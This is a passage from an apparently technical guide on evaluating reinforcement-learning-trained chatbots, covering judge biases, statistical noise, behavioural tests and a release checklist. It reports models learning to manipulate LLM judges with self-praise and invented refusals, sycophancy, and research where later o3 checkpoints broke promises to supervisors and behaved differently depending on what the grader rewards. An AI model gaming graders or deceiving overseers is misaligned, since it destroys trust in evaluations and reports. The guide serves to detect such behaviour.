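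Teams should choose the stopping rule before the run. If each checkpoint answers 400 prompts and an independent judge compares the answers with a fixed baseline, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 2-point fall between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise. If the errors are independent, an average of three checkpoints has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.0 points. A reasonable rule is to stop when the latest three-checkpoint average is 4 points below the best earlier one and a fresh set of prompts confirms the fall. The team can then go back to a checkpoint saved before the decline.

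A plateau in the independent score is also a reason to stop training. If the score has been flat for several checkpoints while divergence keeps growing, more training adds risk without a visible benefit.

### How the evaluation can pick the winner

The same answers can win or lose depending on how a team tests them. Frick and colleagues gave judge models from 2024 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's instructions and 59% with AlpacaEval's. The table lists this result with other measured effects.

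| What changed | One result | The other result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | 68% of verdicts correct | 59% | Frick and colleagues |
| Judge model, 4B story judges | Ratings imply a 69% win rate | 42.5% | Raychev and colleagues |
| Judge model, 14B story judges | Ratings imply an 82% win rate | 62.5% | Raychev and colleagues |
| Prompt set (and baseline model) | 89.6% on creative writing | 39.1% on hard prompts | *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* |
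| Decoding | Accuracy up 23 points at temperature 1 | Up 3.5 points with the most probable tokens | Wang |
| Random seed | Accuracy down 0.8 points | Up 5.2 points | Wang |

The story results compare policies trained with verdict-only judges to policies trained with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge's ratings imply that the verdict-only side wins easily. A different Qwen judge preferred that side on only 17 of 40 prompts for one judge size and 25 of 40 for the other. The samples are small, but both win rates implied by the gold judge's ratings lie outside the 95% intervals around the second judge's results, so a team that used only the gold judge would have been much too confident in the verdict-only side's advantage.

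In the decoding row, Wang found that training made random samples more like the answer that was already most probable under the policy. Users would therefore notice a large improvement when answers are sampled at temperature 1, but almost none when they get the most probable answer. The seed row comes from training on automatically checked answers, so the spread between runs may differ with a learned reward.

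The order in which a judge sees two answers is easy to control and can have a very large effect on the measured win rate. Suppose a judge compares two models on 400 prompts, in both orders. The new model wins in both orders on 150 prompts and loses in both on 110, and on the other 140 the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Always showing the new model first would give it a win rate of 72.5%, and always showing it second would give 37.5%. Counting the 140 prompts as ties, each worth half a win, gives 55%.

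A length correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. It models the log odds of the judge preferring one model's answer as a function of the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. If a model wins 60% of comparisons and its extra length accounts for 0.3 of the log odds, the corrected win rate is 53%. Arena-Hard applies a similar correction for style, which lowered the win rate of a Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge from more than 95% to 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The corrected scores were still far too high because the policy had again learned to manipulate the judge.

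Correcting for length can remove credit for useful detail, so a team should report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Length is a poor guide to correctness. In tests by Frick and colleagues, a baseline that chose answers by length alone was correct 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on coding problems.

Human and model judges make different mistakes. Rushed evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved more wrong answers after training because the answers had become more persuasive. Model judges accepted invented refusals that a reader would reject at once. The two can also disagree on ordinary answers. The gold judge in the story experiments agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs, though some of the disagreement may arise because votes are an indirect sign of quality. A sensible evaluation uses automatic checks for factual questions with definite answers,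 model judges for volume, and unhurried human judges for a random sample and for every kind of answer the policy has not produced before.

### How much of a lead is luck

A model that wins 220 of 400 comparisons has a win rate of 55%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} = 0.025,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 60%, and the result barely rules out a tie. An experiment that has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 prompts. A margin of error of 2 points takes about 2,400. Extra samples on the same prompts help less than new prompts do, because answers to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. More data of either kind leaves the judge's biases exactly where they were.

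Picking the best of several checkpoints adds a further error. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the winner looks about 3.8 points better than it is. Checkpoints are usually tested on the same prompts, which makes their errors similar and reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overestimate falls to 2.7 points.

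Noise also exaggerates real differences between checkpoints. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, we should expect only $2^2/(2^2+2.5^2)$, or 39%, of a checkpoint's measured lead over the average to be real. A checkpoint that measures 5 points better than average is probably about 2 points better.

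The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. The team can use the second set only once, because if they see the result, change the recipe and test again, that set becomes part of the selection. Tuning a judge also requires separate cases for tuning and testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on ten cases and came to fit those cases rather than human judgement in general. In the same project, an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording that the judge favoured.

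Public leaderboards have a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private models and publish only one score. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of their matchups, so a gain that large can easily change a ranking. A published score is more informative if the developer discloses how many variants it tested.

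Comparing training recipes, rather than finished models, requires repeated training runs. If each of two recipes is run three times, and scores from the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean scores is about plus or minus 4.5 points. A 3-point lead would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring recipe is better, even if each model had answered thousands of prompts.

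### Behaviours that an average misses

A model's win rate can rise while the model gets worse in ways that few test prompts reveal. The team should run the tests below on the SFT model, the current release and the candidate, all at the temperature users will get, to see what the latest training changed.

To measure sycophancy, evaluators can ask several hundred factual questions in three versions: one neutral, one in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and one in which the user suggests the right answer. The main result is how often a wrong suggestion changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. The version with the right suggestion helps detect a model that has simply learned to contradict people. A follow-up in which the user objects to a correct answer tests whether the model abandons it. The prompts should also vary what users reveal about themselves, because Williams and colleagues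 found that a policy can learn to encourage only the few users who reward it.

Evaluators can test for false confidence by having the model state a probability with each answer, then grouping the answers by that probability and checking how many in each group are right. If 150 of the 200 answers given at 90% are right, the model is overconfident by 15 points, and with a standard error of 3 points, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Users seldom ask for a number, so people should also sort ordinary answers into confident and hedged ones and compare the error rates. If confident answers are wrong as often as hedged ones, the model's tone is misleading.

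Testing refusals requires two sets of prompts with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless, because a model can score well on the harmful set by refusing everything and on the harmless set by refusing nothing. Readers should also check the reasons the model gives for refusing, since the exploit that fooled gpt-oss-120b was a refusal with a false reason. If none of 300 harmful prompts gets a dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

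Variety needs to be tested both within and across prompts. Within a prompt, counting the distinct points in 16 sampled answers works both during a run and on the finished model. The test across prompts is to check for repeated openings, endings and structures. In one of the high-scoring runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories shared the same first line, a pattern that a judge seeing one pair of stories at a time could not have detected.

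One way to find verbal habits is to count words and short phrases in answers to several thousand fixed prompts and rank them by how much more common they have become since SFT. Testing 10,000 phrases at the usual 5% level would produce about 500 false positives, so each candidate should be checked on a second set of prompts. Separate counts for each selectable personality or system prompt can show where a habit started, as they did with the goblins.

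### Whether good behaviour depends on the grader

Every test above can overrate a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Asking the model about this or stating a grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test.

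The researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. For one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

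The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They pitted the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs. Testing the six pairs with three coding styles and in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

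Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
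| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports.

The two copies differ in which party they believe holds which preference, so the gap between them measures the effect of that belief on behaviour. Documents that made the grader seem more important than the other parties would distort the size of a single gap, but could not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. In a further check, the method correctly identified most models that the researchers had trained to please one party, although a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, its average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

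The evidence still comes from one training run of one family of models, and it does not cover the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The tasks were mostly short programs, and the invented grader was an automatic code grader. Training a chatbot against a learned reward might have a different effect, and vigji tested Olmo 3 separately and did not find the increase. The design also cannot show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to some other goal. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task.

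In a release decision, a good result on prompts recognisable as a test deserves less weight than the same result on prompts that look like ordinary use. Comparing results on the two kinds of prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning dozens of copies of the model, and a large difference is itself a reason for concern.

### A release checklist

The team should agree on the limits before anyone sees the results, since a favourable win rate makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. The numbers below are starting points for a general chatbot, not established standards. A high average should not override a blocking result. After a fix, the team should run the whole list again on fresh prompts, because repeated attempts on the same prompts would eventually pass by luck.

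| Check | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| Human comparison with the current release on 800 unused prompts, in random order | The 95% interval for the win rate extends below 45% |
| Win rates from two unrelated judge models, with and without length correction | The judges pick different winners and nobody can explain why |
| People read 300 random answers | Any repeated trick aimed at a judge, such as self-praise or an invented rule |
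| Sycophancy | Wrong suggestions overturn correct answers clearly more often than in the current release |
| Confidence | Fewer than 80% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct |
| Harmful requests | Any answer in the most severe category, or a clear rise in the others |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A clear rise in refusals |
| Variety | One opening appears in more than 10% of unrelated answers, or distinct answers per prompt fall by a fifth |
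| Verbal habits | A phrase has more than doubled in frequency on both sets of prompts, and its cause is unknown |
| Honesty on obvious tests and on ordinary-looking tasks | The model is clearly less honest when nothing suggests a test |
| Expert testers, with no list of faults to look for | Several report the same concern and nobody has investigated it, even if user trials look good |
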